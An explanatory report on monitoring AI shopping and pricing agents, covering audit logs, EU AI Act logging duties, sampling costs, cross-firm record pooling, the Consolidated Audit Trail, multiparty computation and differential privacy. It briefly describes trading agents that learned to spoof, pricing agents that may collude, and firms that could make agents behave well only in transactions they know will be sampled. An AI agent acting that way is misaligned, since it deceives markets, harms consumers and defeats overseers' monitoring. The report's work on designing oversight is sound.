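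OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define spans for agents and for the tools they call, although their status is still "Development". According to Ren and colleagues, the conventions have no standard fields for some facts that matter in finance, such as when a piece of data was current or the intention behind an order. Shopping records would need fields for the buyer's limits and the rejected offers.

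*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) calls for an industry format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed. Those records would be enough to find every purchase made with a faulty model version. But a list of the data accessed might show only that the agent opened the page for offer B, and the merchant could change that page the next day. To measure the $25 loss, the log has to include the price and noise rating the agent saw.

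Ren and colleagues would also record how entries relate to each other. One link might show that an agent derived a belief from a headline, and another that it used that belief in placing an order. Each link would be labeled as observed, declared or inferred. An investigator who found the fake review could then follow the links to every purchase it influenced.

Better links may help trace where a failure began, which current methods do poorly. In a test on failed jobs involving several agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Another study in the survey found that logs that follow current conventions are much better for detecting a failure than for finding where it began.

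### Tampering, retention and access

An agent provider has a reason to alter the log when its agent makes a bad choice. US securities rules address the same problem for brokers. As Ren and colleagues explain, a broker that keeps electronic records must either use storage that prevents overwriting or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate any altered or deleted record.

A common way to make tampering detectable is to store a short digital fingerprint of each record in the next one. If someone later changes the price of offer B, the record's fingerprint no longer matches the stored copy. A provider that controls the whole chain could recompute every fingerprint, so it should regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider. Merchants could also sign a receipt for each offer they send. These measures protect a record after its creation, but they don't prevent a provider from entering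 a false price at the start or leaving an offer out.

How long to keep a log depends on the harm. A noise complaint arrives within days, while evidence of coordinated pricing may take years to accumulate. Chan and colleagues point out that harm may appear after an agent has stopped running, and that its user may have started another with the same instructions and memory. Investigators would then have to join the two agents' logs.

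Long retention conflicts with privacy. The shopper may have told her agent that she needs a quiet machine because she works nights and sleeps during the day. A provider could keep her original words for a few months and the structured fields, such as the limit, offers, price and model version, for several years. This would preserve most of the price evidence but delete the most personal text. Some business customers want even less logging. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that several companies offered access to language models without keeping inputs or outputs, although one retained them for 72 hours.

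Chan and colleagues would limit both how many records people can see and how much detail they can see. For example, an investigator might be able to search full records only with approved queries. Published totals could include a little random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's purchases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and support monitoring once the system is on the market. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on firms that deploy the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial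 law already requires.

Article 12 states what logs are for, but it lists their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It would therefore not explicitly require even a high-risk purchasing agent to log the offers it rejected. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. If a shopper expected to approve the final choice but the agent treated the purchase as already authorised, a list of tool calls would not show the misunderstanding.

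Most shopping and pricing agents fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as exhaustive. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not ordinary shopping, retail pricing or negotiation between merchants. Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is also missing.

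An agent that buys appliances, or one that sets a retailer's appliance prices, would normally have no logging duty under these articles. An agent that also assessed whether the shopper could afford to pay in instalments might have one. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft guidelines treat a system with a broad purpose as high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is on the list. The Commission would also treat several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company could not escape the rules by splitting a credit assessment among several agents, or simply by having a person approve the result. It could still claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided the system doesn't profile people. The list doesn't cover credit assessments that concern only companies.

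None of these logging duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the required standards, the one on quality management. For now, any company that keeps detailed logs of its shopping agents does so mainly for its own reasons or to comply with other laws.

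### What logging costs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and message quickly becomes impractical. They say engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor. They want companies to log less detail and concentrate on the deployments that could do the most harm. For example, companies would closely monitor an agent that checks whether loan applications comply with the law, but do little monitoring of one that summarises meetings.

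Having an AI model read the logs of agents' purchases is likely to cost far more than storing them. Suppose a marketplace handles one million agent purchases a day and each full log takes up 2 megabytes, enough for the text of about 40 long web pages. Six months of logs would fill about 360,000 gigabytes and cost $7,200 a month to store, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month. At four characters per token (the units in which models process text) and an assumed ten cents per million tokens, one log would cost five cents to read, and a day's logs $50,000. That is $1.5 million a month, about 200 times the storage bill. An agent that worked for hours and saved every reasoning step would produce larger logs, but reading them would still cost more than storing them.

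Screening can take much less computation if a light check decides which cases need a full one. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach for its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for policy violations as it produces them, and that the added computation fell from 23% to about 1%. As an illustration, suppose a full check adds 23% to the computation needed to run the model, a light check adds 0.5%, and the light check flags 2% of traffic for the full one. The total added is 0.5% + 2% × 23%, or just under 1%.

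These classifiers look for prohibited content, and buying a washing machine for $640 involves none. A market monitor would need a different lightweight check, such as whether the agent saw a cheaper offer that met every stated limit. If the logs have structured fields, a computer can make that comparison for a million purchases at almost no cost. The check would miss cases where the limit was vague, like "quiet", or where the provider left the better offer out of the log.

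### How much a sample catches

Network engineers also had too much traffic to record in full, so they often recorded only one in every 1,000 packets. Srikumar and Nguyen offer this as a model for monitoring agents. Whether sampling would work depends on how common the harm is.

If harm occurs in one of every 10,000 purchases on the same marketplace, a million purchases a day include 100 harmful ones. If the marketplace keeps full logs for a random one in 1,000 purchases, the chance that it keeps at least one harmful case is 1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>100</sup>, or about 10%. Over 30 days, there are 3,000 harmful purchases and the chance rises to 95%, but roughly 2,997 of those purchases have no full log.

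Harmful cases may also go unnoticed even when they are logged. After 30 days, the sample contains 30,000 logs, of which about three are harmful. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless logs would produce about 300 false alarms for someone to review. Even if reviewers found all three harmful cases, they would know the rate of harm only roughly, because three cases in 30,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000.

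Logging every purchase by a high-risk group can greatly improve these odds. Suppose newly registered agents make 1% of purchases, or 10,000 a day, and account for half of all harm. The marketplace logs all of these purchases and one in 1,000 of the rest.

| Design | Full logs per day | Harmful cases logged per day | Chance of logging at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
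| Random sample of about 1.1% | 10,990 | 1.1 | 67% |
| All of the high-risk group, and 1 in 1,000 of the rest | 10,990 | 50 | Almost 100% |

Per log, the targeted design captures about 45 times as many harmful cases as the larger random sample. This advantage depends entirely on choosing the right group. If new agents accounted for only 1% of the harm, matching their share of purchases, the targeted design would log 1.1 harmful cases a day, the same as random sampling.

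The marketplace therefore has to keep sampling the supposedly low-risk purchases. In the example, those purchases still include 50 harmful cases a day, and the one-in-1,000 sample has a 78% chance of catching at least one within 30 days. Without that sample, the marketplace would find harm only where it expected it and might conclude that it had chosen the right group.

If a marketplace keeps only a random sample of one full log in 1,000, it will almost certainly have discarded the log of a purchase that a shopper later complains about. It could instead keep every full log until the period for returns and complaints has passed, then delete all but the random sample, the high-risk group and the disputed purchases. It could keep a short structured record of every sale for longer.

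Separate samples also rarely include both sides of the same negotiation. If the shopper's agent provider and the merchant each keep a random one in 1,000 logs, both sides survive in only one case in a million, or one purchase a day. The two companies could fix this by giving each transaction a shared, randomly assigned number and keeping the logs whose numbers end in 000, but a company that knew the rule in advance could make its agents behave well in exactly those transactions. It would be safer if both companies kept every log for a month and an outside body drew the three digits afterwards.

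## Combining records across firms

Even a company that logs every purchase its agents make sees only its own part of the market. Suppose ten agent providers each handle 10,000 appliance purchases a month, and agents normally order the wrong model in about five of every 10,000. One month, each provider finds eight such errors. A single provider would see eight or more by chance in about 13% of months, so none of them has much reason to investigate. Together they have 80 errors instead of the expected 50, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months. If all ten had just adopted the same new version of a base model, the combined records would also suggest a likely cause.

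Price increases pose a similar problem. Suppose three retailers raise the price of a washing machine from $640 to $670 in the same week. Anyone can see the new prices, and each retailer's log shows that its own wholesale cost did not change. But an investigator needs cost records from all three to rule out the innocent explanation that one retailer's costs rose and the others followed.

The firms may also prefer not to find out whether their pricing agents are colluding. Reid and colleagues point out that firms usually gain from such collusion at consumers' expense. They propose that each firm sign its own part of a shared record and that common identifiers link the parts. A signature does not prove that an event happened, but it stops a firm from later disowning what it reported.

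### Four places where records could meet

| Place | What it would see | Reason to look | Reason not to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Every listing and sale on its site, and both sides of negotiations held there | Shoppers may leave if they get bad deals | Its commission often rises with the price |
| Payment network | Amounts, merchants and times across many sites, for agents it recognises | Fraud and disputed payments cost its member banks money | High prices cost it nothing, and it rarely sees the product |
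| Industry body | Whatever its members agree to send | Members all lose from fraud and faulty models | Members may profit from the pattern, and can leave |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Its job is to protect consumers or competition | It has many other duties and limited resources |

A marketplace has the most detailed view, but its incentives are mixed. If it charges a 10% commission, it earns $64 on a $640 machine and $67 on a $670 one. A coordinated rise from $640 to $670 would increase its revenue unless unit sales fell by more than about 4.5%.

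An industry body is better suited to problems that hurt all its members. The ten agent providers above would all benefit from learning that a model update was causing errors. Three retailers profiting from a price rise would have no such reason to disclose their costs, so detecting coordinated pricing probably requires a public authority or a marketplace willing to make them do so.

### The flash crash

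The most important precedent comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Reid and colleagues estimate that shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Trading programs in several markets were reacting to one another, and no single exchange had a record of the whole sequence.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the derivatives regulator took almost five months to publish a joint account. They found that a mutual fund had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

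This account left out Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London. In 2015, US prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. They said these orders had added to the downward pressure on prices on the day of the crash.

Regulators had difficulty partly because they had no single record of orders across markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining the older sources as slow and error-prone. Staff had to translate records into one format and then match them on shared fields. Some sources lacked suitable shared fields, so staff could not match their records accurately.

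### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a single record on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. It adopted the requirement as Rule 613 in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

Exchanges and brokers must report every order for US shares or options, along with any transfer to another firm, change, cancellation or resulting trade. The system links these reports so that regulators can follow one order across many firms. Firms generally report by the next morning, so regulators can use the trail to investigate a crash but not to stop one in progress. The trail also does not cover futures, the market in which the mutual fund was selling in 2010, so investigators would still have to combine it with other data to reconstruct a similar crash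 today.

The trail takes in far more data and costs far more to run than planned. The 2016 plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of $55.8 million. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the budget for 2026, after several rounds of cuts, is about $156 million. By autumn 2025 the system had cost more than $500 million to build, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

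Exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group sued over the funding plan, and a federal court invalidated it in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court put its decision on hold so the SEC could do an economic analysis. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, blames the cost overruns partly on insular decision-making in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

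Privacy was the other main dispute. The original plan would have put the personal details of millions of investors in one database. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The system instead uses a coded customer identifier that can link one person's orders at different brokers. In 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they already held.

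These changes make a leak less harmful, but they also slow investigations. A regulator that finds a suspicious pattern in the trail must use other sources, including a request system from the late 1980s, to learn who was behind it.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take over the trail, with funding from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC or a body it chooses. The plan is meant to save more than $100 million a year, according to Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The head of the American Securities Association, which has led opposition to the trail's data collection, welcomed the plan, although he called the existing system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Moving the data to a government agency may not solve that problem, since a lapse involving sensitive data at the SEC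 had intensified calls to remove investors' identifiers.

The SEC's proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual orders and certain other reports could be off by up to a second. The comment period runs until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will issue a final rule.

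### What carries over to shopping agents

A monitor of agent purchases could copy the trail's basic method. The shopper's agent, the merchant and the bank could all record a purchase under the same transaction number, and a coded identifier could link a principal's purchases through different agent providers. The records would also need timestamps, though most shops would not need 50-millisecond accuracy. If retailers change prices every ten minutes, clocks accurate to a few seconds will usually show which retailer changed its price first.

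The products are harder to compare than shares. Every ordinary share in a company is the same, so an investigator can compare two prices directly. But a $640 washing machine with free installation may be a better deal than the same machine at $600 without it. Financial orders are also easier to record. An instruction to buy 100 shares for at most $50 each fits into a few standard fields, but "find me a quiet machine" does not.

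Finance also has a known list of firms that must report. A broker has to register before it can trade for customers, and the SEC can penalise a broker that fails to send its records. But anyone can open an online shop or run an agent, and they often do so from another country.

Storage would probably be cheap at first. The audit trail costs about $1 per million events, based on its 2026 budget and 2024 volume. If agents made a million purchases a day and each purchase produced 50 short, structured events, storing and processing them at that rate would cost less than $20,000 a year. The fixed costs of building the system, agreeing on formats and getting thousands of merchants to report would be far larger.

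The volume of data could grow quickly, however, because a useful record includes offers that the agent rejected. The equivalent in finance is a quote that nobody accepts. According to the SEC, the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that personal assistants may negotiate more and more frequently to get better deals. The number of offers to store could then rise many times over without any increase in sales.

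### Designs for agent markets

The simplest proposal, from Reid and colleagues, is for a marketplace to make data sharing a contractual condition of entry. Every firm that deploys an agent there would have to supply records from its own monitoring, which the marketplace could then search for patterns across supposedly independent sellers. Sharing has to be compulsory because collusion is profitable, and a voluntary scheme would mainly attract firms with nothing to hide. But sellers could move to a marketplace that requires less data, and each marketplace could monitor only activity on its own site.

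Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a broader system for finance, with four layers:

- Software beside each model checks its behaviour and can block it within milliseconds.
- Each firm combines the reports from all its models and can restrict them.
- Regulators run modules that collect anonymised, aggregated data from many firms and look for collusion, concentration or coordinated attacks.
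- Independent auditors check the system.

They illustrate the design with spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price with no intention of trading. In earlier simulations, trading agents learned to spoof when their only goal was profit. A check on one agent might catch a crude case. If several agents in a firm each placed part of the deceptive pattern, only the firm's combined order records would reveal it. If the agents belonged to different firms, only the regulator's module could detect the pattern.

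Aggregation is the weak point. If each firm sends only daily totals, the regulator loses the order and timing of individual actions, which are the main evidence of spoofing. Likewise, three retailers' average weekly prices would not show which of them changed its prices first. A sector-wide module would need either more detailed records or a way for firms to compute the relevant pattern before they aggregate. Kurshan and colleagues do not test the full design, and the simulations they cite cover only parts of it.

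Tomašev and colleagues focus on what happens after a monitor spots a problem. AI overseers would watch transactions in real time and flag possible fraud or instability. Automated systems would then place temporary holds on suspicious accounts or transactions and gather the relevant records. People would review only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

Combining records across firms would require a tamper-proof record of all agent actions and audit trails in a standard format. However, Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to use unlinkable proofs, which would stop a monitor from grouping suspicious purchases by operator. The designers of a real system would have to decide who, if anyone, could link one operator's transactions.

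### Legal routes to platform data

A marketplace can set terms for its sellers, but outsiders usually need legal powers to get data from the marketplace. In the European Union, the main route is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon and Temu. Regulators can demand the data they need to check whether a platform complies with the Act. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

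A researcher could try to use Article 40 to compare what agents and people pay on a large marketplace. But the research must concern a "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. The definition includes harm to the fundamental right to consumer protection, but does not mention high prices or coordinated pricing. The article also does not cover payment networks or agent providers that do not run a very large platform or search engine.

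Competition authorities can often get information from more kinds of company. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission can order firms to provide information for a study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight companies, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, to learn about services that use personal data to set individual prices. A study like this describes one period in detail, but it cannot replace continuous monitoring.

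### Computing a total without sharing the records

Firms may be more willing to contribute if nobody else can read their figures. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. Kurshan and colleagues mention it as one way to protect the confidentiality of firms that report to a sector-wide module.

Suppose three retailers want to know the total number of washing machines they sold to AI agents. Retailer A sold 120, B sold 300 and C sold 80. Each retailer splits its figure into three random-looking numbers and sends one to each of three independent servers. A retailer's three numbers add up to its true figure if you drop the thousands digit from the sum.

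| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer A | 417 | 902 | 801 | 120 |
| Retailer B | 255 | 610 | 435 | 300 |
| Retailer C | 733 | 48 | 299 | 80 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 405 | 560 | 535 | 500 |

Each server adds up the numbers it received and publishes only its total. The three totals give the correct answer, 500, but the numbers held by any one server don't reveal any retailer's sales. Anyone who had the numbers all three servers received could work out each retailer's sales, so different organisations should run the servers.

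More complex versions can compute correlations or compare prices. The method does not check whether the inputs are true, so retailer A could enter 20 instead of 120. It works best when investigators know in advance what they want to calculate. An investigator looking for an unfamiliar pattern may need to explore the underlying records directly.

### Adding noise to protect individuals

An accurate total can reveal private information about one person. If a marketplace reports 500 agent purchases of a sensitive medicine, then 501 after adding one more person's records, anyone who knows whose records were added can infer that this person bought the medicine. Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to published results.

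Formally, take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's records. A method *M* satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so an observer learns very little about whether any particular person is in the data. Smaller values of ε give more privacy and need more noise.

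A common method for counts is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and most likely to give values near zero. Its scale is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. If each person makes at most one purchase and ε is 0.1, the scale is 1/0.1 = 10. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14.

Noise of about 14 makes almost no difference to a count of 10,000, where it is 0.14% of the total, but it is 71% of a count of 20. If 20 people complained about a new shopping agent, the published figure would fall between −10 and 50 in 95% of cases, so a monitor could not tell from it whether there was a serious cluster of complaints or none. Differential privacy therefore suits broad market statistics much better than the search for rare harms.

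Protecting a company takes far more noise than protecting a shopper. If one retailer can account for up to 1,000 purchases, hiding its contribution with the same ε requires noise with a standard deviation of about 14,000, enough to make even the count of 10,000 useless. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. After 30 daily reports at ε = 0.1, the total is 3 for a shopper who might appear in all of them, and the limit on how much that shopper's data can change the probability of any published result rises from a factor of 1.105 to about 20.

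A monitor could add noise only to the totals it publishes and let authorised investigators use exact records to examine the 20 complaints. But this brings back the risk of exact records being stolen from a central database, because noise in the published totals doesn't protect them.

### Could pooled data help rivals coordinate?

A system built to detect coordinated prices could make coordination easier. Rivals that want to keep prices high need to know when one of them secretly offers a discount, and a shared record of actual prices would let them see this.

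In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers charged, hoping to encourage competition. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded in 1997 that the published data had probably reduced competition among the suppliers.

US antitrust agencies once offered guidance on exchanging such data safely. The policy was written for health care, but other industries also followed it. A third party had to manage the survey, the data had to be at least three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five firms, none of which contributed more than 25%. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, partly out of concern that modern algorithms can extract useful information about competitors even from old or aggregated data.

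In the safest arrangement, retailers would send prices and costs to a monitor, which would return only questions or findings addressed to a particular firm. Any public statistics would be delayed and would combine data from many sellers. These rules are easier to enforce at a public authority than at an industry body, whose members are the firms that should not see each other's data. A marketplace that sells its own products should also keep the pooled records away from the staff and agents that set its prices.

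### Markets with no collection point

Most of these designs depend on an organisation that many transactions pass through, but agents that deal with one another on the open web have no such organisation between them. Reid and colleagues note that the monitoring a marketplace operator could do would not work there, because nobody can see enough of the transactions or is responsible for maintaining the system. They list possible substitutes, such as combining results from volunteers or inferring patterns from partial data, but these methods are at an early stage.

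Records from firms that volunteer them may also be unrepresentative of the market. Suppose firms that handle 40% of agent purchases share their records, and 1% of those purchases involve a hidden charge. If the rate is 6% among the other firms, the market rate is 4%, four times the rate in the volunteers' records. Collecting more records from the same firms would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

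Payment networks and large agent providers are the closest substitutes for a central collection point, though only the providers' records include rejected offers. Muse alone places about half of the agent orders on Forter's network, so a few providers may already hold most of the evidence about how agents search and choose. An authority could get much of what it needs from them, but it would be relying on records kept by the firms whose agents it was monitoring.

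## Measuring adoption and concentration

Once a monitor has combined records from several firms, it can calculate the share of a market that agents handle and the number of independent parties that control those agents. Both figures depend heavily on what the monitor decides to count.

### Shares, sides and autonomy

The basic measure of adoption is the number of agent-mediated transactions divided by all transactions in the same market and period. It can also be calculated using the value of transactions instead of their number. Suppose a marketplace sells 1,000 appliances in a month for $500,000. Buyers' agents take part in 60 of the sales, sellers' agents in 300, and both in 40. Agents are then involved in 60 + 300 − 40 = 320 sales, or 32%. The share is 6% if only sales with buyers' agents count, and 4% if only sales with agents on both sides count. If the 60 purchases by buyers' agents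 averaged $750, they would account for 9% of the money spent. A monitor should publish separate figures for the buying and selling sides, because a single total does not show which is growing.

The selling side can also change suddenly. If a large retailer lets an agent set all its prices, the share of its sales priced by agents can go from zero to 100% in a day, although only one firm has changed. It helps to report the number of firms using agents alongside the share of sales.

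Agents also differ in how much they do without a person. For purchases, a simple measure of autonomy is the share of agent spending that no person approved before payment, which signed purchase mandates can record. For pricing agents, it is the share of price changes that took effect without approval. A manager who accepts 2,000 price changes in ten minutes takes an average of 0.3 seconds on each. Because such approvals mean little, a monitor should also record how often people reject or alter the agent's proposals.

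### Indicators from financial regulation

Financial regulators have developed the most detailed list of indicators. It appears in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The report divides the indicators into direct ones, which measure the thing of interest, and proxies, which measure something thought to move with it.

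Its direct indicators of adoption include inventories of what financial institutions use AI for, broken down by activity, type of AI (such as generative or agentic) and importance to the business. Regulators could also track the share of institutions that use AI, by size, use and model, and add qualitative information from interviews and company statements. The proxies are AI patents, AI-related jobs, and spending on technology or research. Analysts can supplement these by searching company filings for discussion of AI.

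Proxies for adoption are easier to collect than direct measures, but they can mislead. AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks rose for most of the past decade, then levelled off for three years. Someone who tracked only patents might have concluded that adoption had stalled just as generative AI was spreading. A bank that rents a model has nothing to patent, and renting was becoming more common, at least in Britain, where outside suppliers implemented 17% of AI uses in financial services in 2022 and 33% in 2024. In retail, AI-referred traffic is large and easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of how much agents buy.

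The Financial Stability Board has a separate list for dependence on AI suppliers. The right-hand column below adapts that list to markets where agents buy and sell.

| Indicator for financial institutions | Equivalent for agents that buy and sell |
|---|---|
| Share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers | Share of retailers that rent a pricing agent instead of building one |
| Reports of serious incidents at AI suppliers | Reports of faults that stopped agents from buying or changed their prices |
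| Register of critical AI services and their suppliers | List of the agent providers and base models that large marketplaces rely on |
| Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group | Number of agent providers that use the same base model |
| Number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations | Number of the ten largest retailers whose pricing would stop without an outside model |
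| Relative cost and performance of widely used AI services | Whether a provider could change base models without paying more or buying worse |

The Board doesn't label these six as direct or proxy measures. By its definitions, the number of critical services that rely on one supplier is a direct measure of dependence. Cost and performance are only a proxy for how easily a firm could switch, since a model that performs as well and costs the same may still take months to install.

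Even the direct indicators depend on firms classifying their systems in the same way. When institutions modify an outside model, some classify it as "third-party" and others as "internally developed". If ten retailers adapted the same base model and five classified the result as internally developed, a register would show five dependent firms instead of ten.

### What general business surveys capture and miss

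The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six groups, and each group receives the survey every 12 weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). In May, about 14% of retail businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

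The trend in businesses' AI use is hard to read because the U.S. Census Bureau has changed its survey question twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, and then asked about use in "any of its business functions". The share of businesses with at least 250 employees answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, but much of that jump probably came from the new wording.

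Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new examples include virtual customer service agents and pricing. They should help retailers recognise that they should report a pricing agent, but a retailer that already had one may now switch its answer from no to yes.

A yes still reveals very little about agents, because it could come from a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot or from one whose agent sets every price. The survey also misses buyers' agents almost entirely, since a shop that sells half its stock to them but uses no AI itself would correctly answer no. It covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out one-person online sellers, who are important on marketplaces. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists other exclusions,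 including farms, the central bank, and funds and trusts.

The survey has a response rate of only about 10%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a longer set of questions that the Bureau added last winter. If firms that are keen on AI are more likely to answer, the published share is too high. Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of the firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, while sourcing and distribution were among the functions least likely to involve AI. At the time 18% of firms used AI, so about 9% of all firms used it in sales and marketing, including those that used it to write advertisements.

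### Why the published figures disagree

Other sources give much higher figures than the Census Bureau. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Bureau's results with one survey of individuals and another of senior executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a McKinsey survey and payment data from Ramp, which supplies businesses with payment cards.

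| What the source counts | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US establishments (Census Bureau) | Late 2026 | 25% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees (Census Bureau) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees, with senior executives answering | November 2025 | 78% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, with senior executives answering | Published February 2026 | 69% |
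| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for an AI product | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents, in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Adoption estimates differ partly because some count every firm equally and others weight firms by employment. Suppose 95 firms have 10 employees each and five have 1,000 each. If 15 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, then 19% of firms use it, but those firms employ 70% of the workers. Weighting also matters a lot in practice, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms and 56% of employment.

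Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in the unit counted are the biggest reason for the gap between the Census figure of 18% at the end of 2025 and the executives' 78%. But weighting the Bureau's answers by employment raises its figure only to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Some of the remaining 46 points may come from the mix of firms sampled, and the rest probably comes from how the questions were worded and who answered them. For example, executives may count minor uses or feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

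Payment data do not depend on what people choose to report. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, apparently based on the same Ramp data. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses and may be more inclined to buy software. The measure also omits firms that use only free tools.

A market monitor should weight survey answers by sales rather than by the number of firms or employees, because a two-person company might sell $50 million of appliances a year through a pricing agent.

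Some surveys cover agents specifically. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting agentic AI, with 29% only piloting it and 23% at a more mature stage. These figures don't measure how many transactions the agents carried out.

Surveys may be slow to add better questions. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes the Bureau's plans to add regular questions on generative AI and its effects on employment, but these would not measure agents' purchases or sales. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the Foundation for American Innovation asks the Bureau to find out how much of a firm's AI spending supports agents. That would help, but an agent that costs $100 a month could be setting the prices on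 $10 million of sales. It would be more useful to ask what share of a firm's sales, by value, were made at prices that software set without a person's approval.

### The Herfindahl index

A market with 50 operators could still be a near-monopoly if one of them makes 90% of the sales. The Herfindahl index takes the sizes into account. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the percentage share of party *i* in a market with *n* parties, the index is

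*H* = *s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>.

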